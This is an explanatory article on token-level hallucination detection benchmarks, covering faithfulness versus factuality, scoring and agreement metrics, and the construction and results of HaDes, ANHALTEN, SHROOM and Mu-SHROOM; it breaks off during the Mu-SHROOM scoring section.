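# Token-level hallucination detection benchmarks and evaluation against parallel corpora

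## What counts as a hallucinated token, and what counts as a source

Language models often write fluent text that is false or unsupported by their input, which researchers call hallucination. A hallucination detector tries to find such content in generated text. Many detectors give one verdict on a whole answer, but a token-level detector labels each word or piece of a word. A token-level hallucination benchmark consists of texts in which people or other models have already marked the errors, and a rule for scoring detectors against those marks.

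Benchmarks differ in what source, if any, they provide for checking the generated text. A judge can compare a machine translation with the original sentence, or a summary with its article. A chatbot's answer to a general-knowledge question has no such source, so the judge has to rely on memory or look things up.

The choice of source decides which words count as errors. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on open-ended question answering might call it correct. Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination rests on three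 choices, which benchmark designers often leave unstated: what source is treated as true, how much of it the model could see, and which information takes precedence when two pieces conflict.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is a generated text's agreement with its source. Factuality is its agreement with the world, regardless of the source. A text can have either without the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model writes 1998. The answer is factually correct but unfaithful, because a faithful answer would have repeated the context's wrong date.

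Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often summaries contain material that the source does not support, and how often those summaries are still true. They collected one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from four systems, plus the sentence a journalist had written for each article. Three annotators per summary marked every span that the article did not support. For each system, between 73 and 79 per cent of summaries contained at least one word that all three had marked. In a second round, annotators with access to Wikipedia and Google Search checked whether the flawed system summaries were true. For the best system, 26.9 per cent of summaries were faithful and a further 7.8 per cent were unfaithful but true. Accepting true but unfaithful summaries therefore made only a small difference, since most of what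 the systems added was false.

Researchers still disagree about whether adding true information that is not in the source is a fault. Maynez and colleagues would accept it if it improves the summary, but a benchmark that scores faithfulness has to count it as an error.

Unfaithful content is either intrinsic, meaning it distorts something in the source, or extrinsic, meaning it adds something the source does not contain. *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (Zhou, Neubig and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with one translated sentence, in which the system wrote "Jerry" where the original had Mike (intrinsic) and added "happily", which matched nothing in the original (extrinsic). Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source count as neither. An extrinsic addition need not be false. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*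 (2022) gives the example of a summary reporting that China had begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article neither mentioned nor ruled out.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" in a newer, competing sense, for content inconsistent with a model's training data, and separates hallucination from factuality. By this definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The definition is coherent but hard to apply from outside, because few people can search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore build their questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models were trained on. The older sense, in which output is judged against the source, suits translation and summarisation better.

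### Source, reference and evidence

Three kinds of text can serve as the standard for an output, and the literature often uses one word for all of them.

The source is the text a model received to translate, summarise, simplify or answer from. A reference is a text a person wrote for the same purpose as the output, such as a human translation of the same sentence. Evidence is anything a judge consults other than the source, such as an encyclopedia article or a page of search results.

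A reference is a poor substitute for the source, as Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*. In their example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," the proposal could belong to either man. A human translator may have to pick one, for reasons of grammar or taste, and a machine translation that picks the other then looks wrong beside the reference although the source permits it. The output and reference can also share a reading that the source does not support. References are not always faithful either. In the BBC study, 76.9 per cent of the journalists' own sentences contained material that the article below them did not support, mostly because the journalists knew more than that article said.

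A parallel corpus is a collection of paired texts that should have the same content. The classic case is sentences aligned with their translations, but original and simplified sentences can form one too. Saad, Langlois and Smaïli (2025), in *Building and Aligning Comparable Corpora*, contrast this with a comparable corpus, whose documents share only a topic. They reproduce two Euronews reports on the same corruption index. The English report ranks the United States nineteenth, which the French report doesn't mention, and the French headline is about Spain, which the English report leaves out. Anyone who treated the French report as the source of the English one would mark accurate sentences as hallucinated.

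The word "should" in that definition matters because people often build parallel corpora by automatic web scraping, so alignment is worth checking before relying on it. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), an audit of text collections for Lombard, a language of northern Italy, examined a corpus that supposedly held more than 8.5 million Lombard–English pairs. The auditors found that 99 per cent of the sample they read was unusable noise.

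### One wrong weekday

A machine translation system might translate the French notice "La réunion aura lieu jeudi à Lyon" as "The meeting will take place on Tuesday in Lyon", although *jeudi* means Thursday.

A judge who has only the English sentence will find nothing wrong with it. The grammar is fine, people hold meetings on Tuesdays, and Lyon is a real city. A detector given only that sentence can estimate how likely each word is in context, but "Tuesday" and "Thursday" fit equally well.

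An encyclopedia is little help because it has an article on Lyon but none on this meeting. The weekday can be checked only against the French sentence, which shows that "Tuesday" is an intrinsic error and every other word is correct.

Comparing the machine output with a human translation would also reveal the wrong weekday. But if the translator wrote "We are meeting in Lyon on Thursday", the output would also differ from it in half a dozen harmless words, and an evaluator would need a way to separate those from the error. If the translator had also mistakenly written "Tuesday", the comparison would miss the error.

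The undecided case is difficult for benchmark builders because every token needs a label. Liu and colleagues' unified definition marks a claim that nobody can evaluate as unknown, not as a hallucination. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead counted such claims as hallucinated. They had a language model with web search label the names, dates and citations in long answers as supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information, and then treated the last two as hallucinations. That choice is defensible for an answer full of checkable facts. Applied to the Lyon notice, however, it would label both the incorrect "Tuesday" and a correct "Thursday" as hallucinated, because a search would find nothing on either.

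The source itself can be wrong. If the notice contained a misprint and the meeting really was on Tuesday, a translation that says Tuesday would be factual but still unfaithful to the source.

### Two meanings of "reference-free"

Detectors labeled "reference-free" take quite different inputs. In *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the HaDes dataset, the term means that the detector receives only the generated text.

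In translation research, the same label means that the source text is available but a human translation is not. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) defines reference-less metrics as those that compare a translation only with its source text, and Gain and colleagues use "reference-free" in the same way. A detector of this kind could catch the wrong weekday by checking the translation against the French notice.

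The two usages classify the same system differently. Zhou and colleagues stress that their detector needs no reference at run time, because it reads only the source sentence and the output. The HaDes paper lists their work among the "reference-based" methods because it counts the source as a kind of reference. Both usages are valid, but a reader who compares two "reference-free" scores without checking what each detector was given may be comparing a system that could check the output against a source with one that could not.

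### From whole responses to single characters

Annotators can label a whole response, a sentence, a span (a run of adjacent words or characters), a token or a character. Language models split text into tokens that need not match words, so one model may treat "Tuesday" as a single token and another may split it in two. Character labels don't depend on how a model splits text, and Mu-SHROOM, a set of chatbot answers in fourteen languages, uses them.

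Fine labels are easy to convert into coarse ones. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) marks a token as hallucinated if any part of it overlaps an annotated span, and applies the same rule to sentences. By that rule, the Lyon translation contains one hallucinated word out of nine, or one hallucinated sentence out of one. Sentence labels can't be converted back into word labels, because they don't show which word was hallucinated. To get spans from tokens, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector to give each token a score between 0 and 1, keeps the tokens above a threshold, and joins neighbouring ones.

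Knowing which tokens are wrong is useful in practice. An editor who knows that only "Tuesday" is wrong can replace it and keep the rest, and Huang and Lane give this kind of post-editing as a main reason for span labels. The gain could be larger during generation. Liu and colleagues proposed HaDes partly in the hope that a system could spot a doubtful token and lower its probability before committing to it. Obeso and colleagues built a detector that flags invented names and dates as the model produces them, and showed that a model can use the warning to decline to answer. Methods that extract whole claims before verifying them have to wait until the sentence is complete.

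The boundaries of a hallucinated span can be unclear. Obeso and colleagues note that the only wrong token in "born in 2002" may be the final "02", yet an annotator will probably mark the whole phrase. A detector that finds only the error then appears to have missed most of the span. Omissions are also a problem because they leave no token to label. If the system had written "The meeting will take place in Lyon", it would have left out the day, but no token in the output would be wrong. Zhou and colleagues leave such omissions unmarked, so a text with no hallucinated tokens can still be an incomplete translation.

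### Scoring detectors and comparing annotators

Suppose a system translates the notice as "The annual meeting will take place on Tuesday in Lyon", which has ten tokens if each word counts as one. The two hallucinated tokens are "annual", which is extrinsic, and "Tuesday". A detector might flag "on", "Tuesday" and "Lyon".

| | The | annual | meeting | will | take | place | on | Tuesday | in | Lyon |
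|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated, here 1 of 3, or 0.33. Recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flagged, 1 of 2, or 0.50. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.33 × 0.50 / (0.33 + 0.50) = 0.40

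Accuracy is misleading here because a detector that flags nothing labels eight of the ten tokens correctly, one more than the detector in the table, yet finds no hallucinations. Its recall is zero, and scorers conventionally set its F1 to zero as well. But F1 can be high for a detector that flags every token, which has perfect recall and a precision equal to the share of hallucinated tokens in the text. On this sentence it scores 0.33, close to the detector in the table. If half the tokens were hallucinated, it would score 0.67 without distinguishing hallucinated tokens from correct ones. An F1 score therefore means little unless you know how common hallucinations are in the dataset.

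The gold labels come from annotators, who disagree. Counting how often they agree flatters them when errors are rare. Let two annotators read 100 tokens and mark five each, with no token in common. They agree on the 90 tokens that both left alone. Two people marking five per cent of tokens at random would agree on 90.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

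A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so these two annotators did slightly worse than chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists this kind of label imbalance among the factors that influence agreement estimates. Fleiss's kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing labels and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. On complete yes-or-no labels, the two measures are nearly equal. For example, *SPOT* (2025), a corpus of French online conversations with three annotators, has a kappa of 0.8036 and an alpha of 0.8037. By convention, a kappa above 0.61 is substantial and an alpha of 0.8 or more is reliable.

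High agreement can reassure a benchmark builder that the guidelines were clear, but *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cautions that it does not prove the labels are valid. For example, three people who saw only the English version of the Lyon notice would probably all leave "Tuesday" unmarked.

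## HaDes: altered Wikipedia passages

HaDes is a set of 10,954 English passages, each with one marked word or phrase that a detector must classify as hallucinated or not. Liu and colleagues published it in 2022 and called the task the first of its kind. Zhou and colleagues had already labelled single tokens, but their detector could read the source sentence. Liu and colleagues wanted detection to work without a source because, for chatbots and auto-complete systems, finding a text to check the output against can be as hard as writing a correct answer.

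The HaDes passages are openings of Wikipedia articles in which a model replaced some of the words, not text that a language model composed itself. People judged the replacements by comparing them with the original wording. This produced consistent labels, but the labels depend on the original text, which detectors never receive.

### Altering the passages

Liu and colleagues sampled first paragraphs from English Wikipedia and dropped any with fewer than five sentences. They left the first two sentences of each paragraph unchanged so that a detector would always have some context. A program hid randomly chosen words in the remaining sentences. It treated a name such as "San Diego" as one unit and never hid punctuation or very common words such as "the".

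BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, then supplied replacements. The program excluded the original token and drew each new one from BERT's ten most likely remaining candidates. BERT filled gaps of more than one token from left to right. Each replacement had as many tokens as the original, but not always as many words. In a passage on Operation Valkyrie, a German emergency plan from the Second World War, "disarm" became "to directly attack" and "working in" became "employed by".

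A passage with several swaps can read smoothly phrase by phrase and still make little sense as a whole. The program therefore made 20 versions of each passage, and Liu and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to measure each version's perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. They kept the version with the lowest perplexity, which they took to be the most fluent, and ended up with about a million altered passages.

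### Judging the swaps

Crowd workers in North America saw the original and altered passages together, with one replacement highlighted. They judged whether the replacement was consistent with the original, given the context. In the Valkyrie passage, "employed by" counted as consistent with "working in", but "to directly attack" was a hallucination because the original wording was "disarm". To qualify, workers had to answer eight of ten test questions correctly. Liu and colleagues also checked the work of anyone who always gave the same answer or spent less than ten seconds per item on average.

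Four people judged each item, or up to six if the first four did not settle it. Liu and colleagues chose an even number because five people answering a yes-or-no question always produce a majority, so no disputed item would have gone to extra judges.

Liu and colleagues annotated 12,719 items this way, discarded the 1,765 that never reached a majority, and kept 10,954. The judges were unanimous on 71 per cent of the annotated items, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87, above the conventional threshold of 0.8. That alpha probably excludes the discarded items. Given the reported vote shares and a roughly even split of labels, including them would give an alpha of about 0.7 at most.

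### Balancing the labels

In the early rounds, annotators marked about 90 per cent of the replacements as hallucinations. BERT could not reuse the original word, so it preserved the meaning only when the replacement was a near-synonym. A detector that always answered "hallucinated" would therefore be right about 90 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues wanted a roughly equal balance of the two labels and fewer items that were too easy to be worth annotating.

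They worked in 14 rounds, which grew from about 200 items to about 4,000. The first round was a random sample. Before each later round, they trained a BERT detector on all labels collected so far, ran it on the unlabelled passages, and discarded items that it classified with very high confidence either way. They also removed probable paraphrases, using the language model RoBERTa to measure how similar each replacement was to the original, and many of the swaps that replaced one name or date with a clearly different one, such as "Monday" with "Tuesday".

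Most of what remained was still hallucinated, so they kept only a fraction *s* of the items that their detector predicted to be hallucinations. They chose the fraction so that the expected numbers of hallucinated and consistent items would match:

s × TP + FN = s × FP + TN, which gives s = (TN − FN) / (TP − FP)

True positives (TP) are items the detector correctly labels as hallucinated, and false positives (FP) are consistent items it labels as hallucinated. True negatives (TN) are items it correctly labels as consistent, and false negatives (FN) are hallucinated items it labels as consistent. Liu and colleagues estimated the rate of each outcome from earlier rounds.

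If 900 of 1,000 candidates are hallucinations, and the detector correctly labels 855 of them and 80 of the 100 consistent items, then *s* is (80 − 45) / (855 − 20), or about 0.04. Keeping 4 per cent of the predicted hallucinations and all the other items leaves about 81 hallucinations and 81 consistent items. The detector missed more than half of these remaining hallucinations, so in this example the procedure makes the set harder as well as more balanced.

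In the finished dataset, 54.5 per cent of the items are hallucinations. Liu and colleagues divided it into 8,754 items for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 for testing.

By filtering out changes to names and dates as too easy, Liu and colleagues also removed many of the errors for which the original is most necessary for detection. A change from "Monday" to "Tuesday" is obvious to someone who can see both versions but, like the wrong weekday in the Lyon notice, may be impossible to spot in the altered text alone.

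### The original text that detectors do not see

In a pilot study described in a footnote, Liu and colleagues first asked annotators to label text that GPT-3 had written freely, which was closer to the problem they wanted to solve. The annotators had trouble agreeing without an original text for comparison, and keeping only the cases they agreed on would have left a small dataset. Liu and colleagues therefore switched to altered passages and asked whether each replacement matched the original.

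The switch solved the annotation problem by letting annotators compare each altered passage with its original. Together, the originals and altered versions form a parallel corpus, aligned almost token for token. A detector has to predict the same labels from the altered passage alone, so HaDes is "reference-free" for the detector. *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals* (2025) describes HaDes as dependent on "reference comparisons", which is true of the labels but not of the detector's input.

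A careful reader could recover some of the labels from the altered text alone. In one passage, a Colombian cyclist who raced from 1985 to 1987 "was born in April, 1992"; in the original, he died then. In another, no tax is due on a retirement scheme until the owner receives benefits "at death", but a reader could guess the original word, "retirement", from common sense.

Other errors leave no such trace in the text. One passage gives an officer the acting rank of brigadier general where the original said major general, and a reader would have to know the officer's career to notice. Another reports a meeting about drug and alcohol problems "for many in their community", where "many" replaced the original's "teenager". Liu and colleagues class this as incoherent or badly worded, but the altered sentence reads well and is an error only in comparison with the original.

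The high alpha therefore shows that people agree when they can compare the two texts. Liu and colleagues report no human score on the detector's version of the task, which their pilot suggests people would find much harder. Without that score, it is difficult to tell how close a detector comes to the best possible result.

Each passage contains several swaps but each item has only one label, so the text around the labelled word can also be false. *ANHALTEN* (Herrlein, Hung and Glavaš, 2024) reproduces a passage about the British television series *Haunted Homes* next to its original. In the altered version, the psychic Mia Dolan has become a writer called Richard Hillier, and the actor Mark Webb has become Paul Newman. The item's label marks one word as not a hallucination. A detector that looks for contradictions would be checking that word against a passage that contains these false names.

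### Offline and online detection

Liu and colleagues tested detectors in two settings. In the offline setting, a detector reads the whole passage, as it would when checking a finished text. In the online setting, it reads only up to the end of the marked span, as it would when checking text as a model generates it.

The HaDes paper tested four pretrained language models with roughly 340 million parameters each. The models' weights were left unchanged, and only a small classifier on top of each model was trained to predict a label from the model's internal representation of the marked span. The paper also tested simpler classifiers, including a support vector machine (SVM), trained on features such as part of speech and word frequency. These worked only offline because some of the features need text from both sides of the span. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it appears only in the online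 setting.

| Detector | Offline accuracy (%) | Offline F1 (%) | Online accuracy (%) | Online F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on features | 63.7 | 56.3 | – | – |
| BERT | 71.9 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 67.8 |
| RoBERTa | 72.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 67.6 |
| XLNet | 72.3 | 68.4 | 70.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-2 | – | – | 71.6 | 68.4 |

The F1 scores measure how well the models find hallucinated spans. RoBERTa had the highest offline accuracy, but BERT and XLNet did better on some other measures, and Liu and colleagues found that no model was clearly best. GPT-2's lead in the online setting was also small, but statistically significant over five runs.

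Seeing the rest of the passage, as offline detectors do, helped only a little. BERT gained about one percentage point, and RoBERTa and XLNet gained about two. Liu and colleagues also cut the text around the marked span to windows of 5 to 160 tokens. BERT improved quickly as the window grew to 80 tokens, then levelled off. The offline advantage was largest at around 75 tokens and disappeared below 20 and above 150. The researchers suggest that a long stretch of preceding text already contains most of what a detector can use. This is encouraging for efforts to stop a model before it writes a false word, but only for errors that context can reveal.

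Liu and colleagues also found that BERT gave hallucinated spans an average probability about four and a half times that of consistent ones, contrary to the common idea that a model is less sure of the words it makes up. They suspect that machine-written text follows a different distribution from human writing, so that many overconfident choices turn out to be false. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible words, was higher for hallucinated spans (2.58 against 1.78), which does fit the common idea.

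Within each group, the standard deviation of the probabilities was more than four times the mean, so a few very likely words could account for much of the difference between the groups. BERT also chose the replacements whose probabilities it then estimated, so the finding may not hold for text that another model wrote freely. It is still a good reason not to assume that false words are always improbable.

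### ANHALTEN, a German version

Herrlein and colleagues translated part of HaDes into German to see whether a detector trained in one language works in another. They machine-translated all 1,000 validation items and 876 training items with DeepL, and a native speaker corrected the results. They could not use the test items because Liu and colleagues had never published the labels.

Their main detector was XLM-R, a model pretrained on many languages. They trained it on English items alone, on English items plus a few German ones, or on uncorrected DeepL translations into German. For the last version, they translated the full training set but discarded more than a quarter of it because the marked spans were wrong after translation.

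| Training data | Offline accuracy (%) | Online accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 62.8 | 63.7 |
| English and 10 German items | 63.9 | 63.5 |
| English and 100 German items | 65.1 | 64.9 |
| English and 876 German items | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| 6,344 uncorrected German items | 66.4 | 67.7 |

XLM-R scored 70.4 per cent offline and 68.8 per cent online on the English items, and between five and eight percentage points lower on the German items when it had no German training. Adding the 876 corrected items made up most of the difference. They were about as useful as seven times as many uncorrected ones, and Herrlein and colleagues conclude that a small amount of careful translation is worthwhile.

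In the offline setting, the English-trained detector caught 85 per cent of the German hallucinations but also flagged 58 per cent of the consistent spans. Training on 876 German items raised its accuracy by five points but lowered its F1 on hallucinations from 69.0 to 66.4 per cent. Choosing by F1 alone would therefore favour the version that was worse at distinguishing hallucinated spans from consistent ones. Flagging every span in this set would give an F1 of about 65.5 per cent.

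ANHALTEN measures how well hallucination detection transfers between languages. Its errors are substitutions that BERT made in English and that were then translated into German, so none were made by a model writing German. The labels still come from a comparison with the original English passages.

### What an accuracy of 72.8 per cent means

Liu and colleagues' recall figures imply that about 47 per cent of the test items are hallucinations, slightly fewer than in the dataset as a whole. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 53 per cent of the time, and one that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 64 per cent. RoBERTa's 72.8 per cent accuracy and 71.1 per cent F1 are clearly better, but not by a wide margin.

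Part of that margin may come from detectors relying on the type of word replaced, which they can do without checking whether a statement is plausible. Liu and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the replaced verbs were consistent with the original, perhaps because verbs such as "make" and "create" are often interchangeable, while more than 90 per cent of the replaced named entities were hallucinations.

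Herrlein and colleagues tested XLM-R in German on balanced sets, in which half the nouns, half the verbs and half the adjectives were hallucinations. Its online accuracy was 65.8 per cent on adjectives, 58.4 per cent on nouns and 52.2 per cent on verbs, which is close to guessing. It detected 16 per cent of the hallucinated verbs. The sets were small, with 62 adjectives and 222 verbs, and an English detector might do better. Even so, the result suggests that XLM-R had mostly learned to label verbs as not hallucinated.

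The HaDes data files that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) released also mark the span to judge in each passage, so the detector only has to classify that span as hallucinated or not, without searching the text for errors. Every marked span is text that BERT substituted for the original, including the "not hallucinated" spans, which happened to keep the meaning. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often a detector would flag unaltered words.

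False alarms would make up a larger share of a detector's flags in ordinary text, where hallucinated words are less common than in HaDes. On the test set, RoBERTa caught 70.7 per cent of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 25.2 per cent of the consistent spans, and 71.4 per cent of its flags were correct. If it had the same error rates on a text of 1,000 tokens, 50 of them hallucinated, it would flag about 35 of the hallucinated tokens and 240 correct tokens. Only about one flag in eight would be right.

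Discarding ties probably made the test easier, because it removed cases that people could not settle even with the original in front of them, but discarding items on which a BERT detector was confident probably made it harder, especially for BERT. These effects may not cancel out, so it is uncertain how accurate these detectors would be on a random sample of altered passages.

A larger doubt is whether BERT's substitutions resemble the mistakes a model makes when writing on its own. *UHGEval* (2023), a benchmark for Chinese language models, argues that randomly altering correct text produces a different distribution of errors from free generation. The construction of HaDes supports this objection, because each replacement has the same length as the words it replaced and appears in a sentence that a person wrote. The dataset therefore contains no invented paragraphs or false conclusions that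 build on an earlier mistake. Liu and colleagues ran their BERT detector on a GPT-3 text about a Canadian agricultural census, and it flagged several phrases that did not belong there. But this was one example, and they had to consult the census questionnaire to judge the result.

### Later use of HaDes

Recent papers borrow ideas from HaDes more often than they report new scores on it, and new scores are hard to obtain because the test labels are unpublished. The validation labels are public, and Liu and colleagues report an offline accuracy of 70.9 per cent for BERT on the validation set. The published results therefore mostly show what small models from 2018 and 2019 could do with their weights frozen, and they are a poor guide to how well today's much stronger models would perform.

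In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) ran Liu and colleagues' code for the HaDes detection method on answers that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 had given to three sets of factual questions. The code used features such as part of speech and word probability. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every possible threshold. The HaDes method scored between 0.46 and 0.69 and came last of six methods in three of the six comparisons. The best method in each comparison scored between 0.66 and 0.86.

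This suggests that the features don't transfer well to answers from newer models, but the evidence is indirect. Gupta and colleagues labelled whole answers instead of tokens, and feature-based detectors were already the weakest on HaDes. A stronger detector trained on the same passages might do better.

The dataset's most lasting contribution has been its task, token-level hallucination detection without a reference. Chandler, Abburi and colleagues (2025), in *Deloitte (Drocks) at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, credit HaDes with making this possible. Later datasets have also used its method of construction, with newer models in place of BERT. Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori (2025), in *SciHallu*, had GPT-4o-mini write five versions of each paragraph from a set of research papers, then chose among them by perplexity and similarity to the original. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes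 a dataset in which language models alter chosen spans of Wikipedia passages, with the original wording kept alongside.

Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, class HaDes as synthetic data. They built their own benchmark, Mu-SHROOM, from answers that language models wrote, an approach that Liu and colleagues had abandoned after their pilot. These answers had no original wording to compare them with, so the researchers gave each annotator a Wikipedia page to check them against.

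## Mu-SHROOM: chatbot answers in fourteen languages

Mu-SHROOM grew out of SHROOM, a 2024 dataset with a simpler task. Both were shared tasks at SemEval, an annual series of competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same test data. SHROOM teams gave one verdict on each output and could compare it with its source, whereas Mu-SHROOM teams had to find exactly where the errors were without seeing a source.

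### SHROOM: one label per output

Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, collected 4,000 English outputs from models that translated a sentence into English, paraphrased a sentence, or defined a word from an example of its use. Each output came with its source and a reference. They were looking for errors in fluent text, and cite a paraphrasing system that turned "I am not sure where my phone is" into a question about how to locate any Android mobile.

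Five annotators judged, yes or no, whether each output contained only supported information. Mickus and colleagues counted information as supported if it could be inferred from the reference, so "my tie is blue" is acceptable if the reference says the tie is the colour of the sky. For the same reason, omissions do not count as errors.

The annotators split three to two on about 30 per cent of the items. In one case, they disagreed about whether "cigarette" covers anything a person can smoke or only tobacco. The best accuracy among the 42 teams was 84.7 per cent on one test set and 81.3 per cent on another, for which teams could also inspect the models that wrote the outputs. Always answering "not a hallucination" would have been right 59.3 and 63.3 per cent of the time, respectively. Mickus and colleagues point out that a detector could match the best scores by guessing on the disputed items.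 If it classified the other 70 per cent correctly and guessed right on half of the disputed ones, its accuracy would be 85 per cent.

### Questions from Wikipedia, answers from memory

For Mu-SHROOM, Vázquez and colleagues replaced the specialised systems with 38 general-purpose, open-weight chatbots, which anyone can download and run. Ten of the fourteen languages have 50 validation answers and about 150 test answers each. Basque, Catalan, Czech and Farsi were surprise languages, so they have no validation set and about 100 test answers each. The test sets contain about 1,900 answers in total.

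For each language, an organiser who knew it well read 200 Wikipedia pages (100 for a surprise language) and wrote one question about each. Every question had to have a definite factual answer, such as a name, a number or a place. The organisers then generated several answers to each question with different models and settings, and chose one for annotation.

The teams received the question, the answer, the model's name and its logits (the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each token), but not the Wikipedia page. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2025) reproduces a test item in which a chatbot was asked when Cape Verde first took part in the Summer Olympics and answered 2000, in Sydney. Neither the question nor the wording of the answer shows whether this is right.

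The chatbot answers without seeing the Wikipedia page, so the page is evidence for checking the answer rather than its source, and Mu-SHROOM measures factuality against Wikipedia. Liu and Chen (2025) point out in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* that a detector therefore has to establish the facts before it can look for errors.

### Why the data cannot give a hallucination rate

The organisers chose fluent, relevant answers that seemed to contain hallucinations or something else worth annotating. This avoided spending annotators' time on correct answers, but the share of wrong answers in the dataset therefore reflects the organisers' choices as well as the chatbots' reliability.

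A detector that marks nothing gets full credit on an answer without hallucinations and no credit on any other, so its average score equals the share of hallucination-free answers. Its published scores imply that a majority of annotators found nothing wrong in 5 of the 154 English answers, 13 of the 152 Spanish ones, and none of the Farsi, Finnish, French, Hindi or Italian ones.

Vázquez and colleagues also checked a random sample of 100 answers in each of nine languages. They found factual errors in 57 of the French answers, whereas all 150 French answers in the test set contain a hallucination. Across the random samples, the number of answers with errors ranged from 46 in Basque to 97 in Arabic.

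Even the random samples are a poor guide to chatbots in general, because most of the models were small and dated from 2023 or 2024. The mix of models also differs between languages. One model, ProjectIndus, wrote 128 of the 150 Hindi test answers, so a difference between Hindi and another language could be due to the models rather than the languages.

Because the selection left so few correct answers, false alarms on them lower a detector's score only slightly. Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025), who won the Spanish competition, say in *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* that their methods still need testing on a set with many more correct answers.

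### Marking the fewest characters

At least three annotators compared each answer with the Wikipedia page the question came from. They highlighted everything the page did not support, marking the fewest characters they would have to change or delete to correct the answer. Vázquez and colleagues encouraged them to mark conservatively and to prefer content words, such as nouns and main verbs, to words such as "the" and "in". Annotators could look at other Wikipedia articles but not search the web or rely on their own knowledge. An accurate detail that Wikipedia doesn't mention would therefore count as a hallucination.

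The minimal-edit rule suits post-editing, but annotators can still disagree about which words to mark. Liu and Chen discuss an answer that gives an Olympic gold medallist a silver medal. One annotator might mark "silver" and another "a silver medal". They agree about the error, but their spans share only 6 of 14 characters. The rule favours "silver", but the guidelines were not strict on this point.

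Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had team members label the English validation set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between their spans and the official ones averaged only 0.43. The best annotator reached 0.48 and the worst 0.37, while the team's best detector reached 0.57. They describe this as "better-than-human accuracy", but also note that their annotators did not have the exact Wikipedia pages and may have followed different guidelines. They found that people often marked different spans even when they agreed about the facts. The comparison therefore shows that the detector's spans were closer to the official ones, but not that it was better at recognising false statements.

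### A disputed definition

The guidelines defined a hallucination as content with facts that the reference does not support, then restated this as an answer being "more specific than it should be". Liu and Chen argue that these are two different ideas, which they connect to the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. Unsupported content mainly violates the principle of quality, which is to say what is true, while excessive detail violates the principle of quantity, which is to say neither too much nor too little.

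Their objection is sound. A silver medal is no more specific than a gold one, so the restatement does not cover the most common kind of factual error. It could also cover text that is not an error. In the answer about the medallist, for example, someone could call "Beijing, China" redundant because the name of the Games already identifies the event. Liu and Chen add that annotators have no clear way to decide how specific an answer should be.

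The restatement makes more sense for SHROOM, where annotators had a text that the output should follow from and could treat anything extra as overgeneration. A chatbot's answer has no such limit, because a helpful answer often contains more than the question requires. It is unclear how much the wording influenced the annotators, who also had the minimal-edit rule and a worked example.

### Agreement, overlap and correlation

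Vázquez and colleagues measure agreement between annotators by adding up the characters that each one marked, then dividing by the number of annotators times the number of characters that at least one of them marked:

agreement = total marks / (annotators × characters marked at least once)

Suppose two annotators mark the same 4 characters and a third marks 10 characters that include those 4. The annotators make 18 marks in total, and 10 characters have at least one mark, so agreement is 18 / (3 × 10) = 0.60.

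To score detectors, the organisers turn the annotations into two kinds of gold label. The majority labels contain every character that more than half of the annotators marked, here the 4 shared characters. A character's soft label is the share of annotators who marked it, which is 1 for those 4 characters, 0.33 for the other 6 marked characters, and 0 for the rest of the answer.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares a detector's marks with the majority labels:

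IoU = characters in both sets / characters in either set

A detector that marks all 10 characters gets an IoU of 4/10 = 0.40, because only 4 of them are in the majority set. Marking just those 4 gives an IoU of 1.

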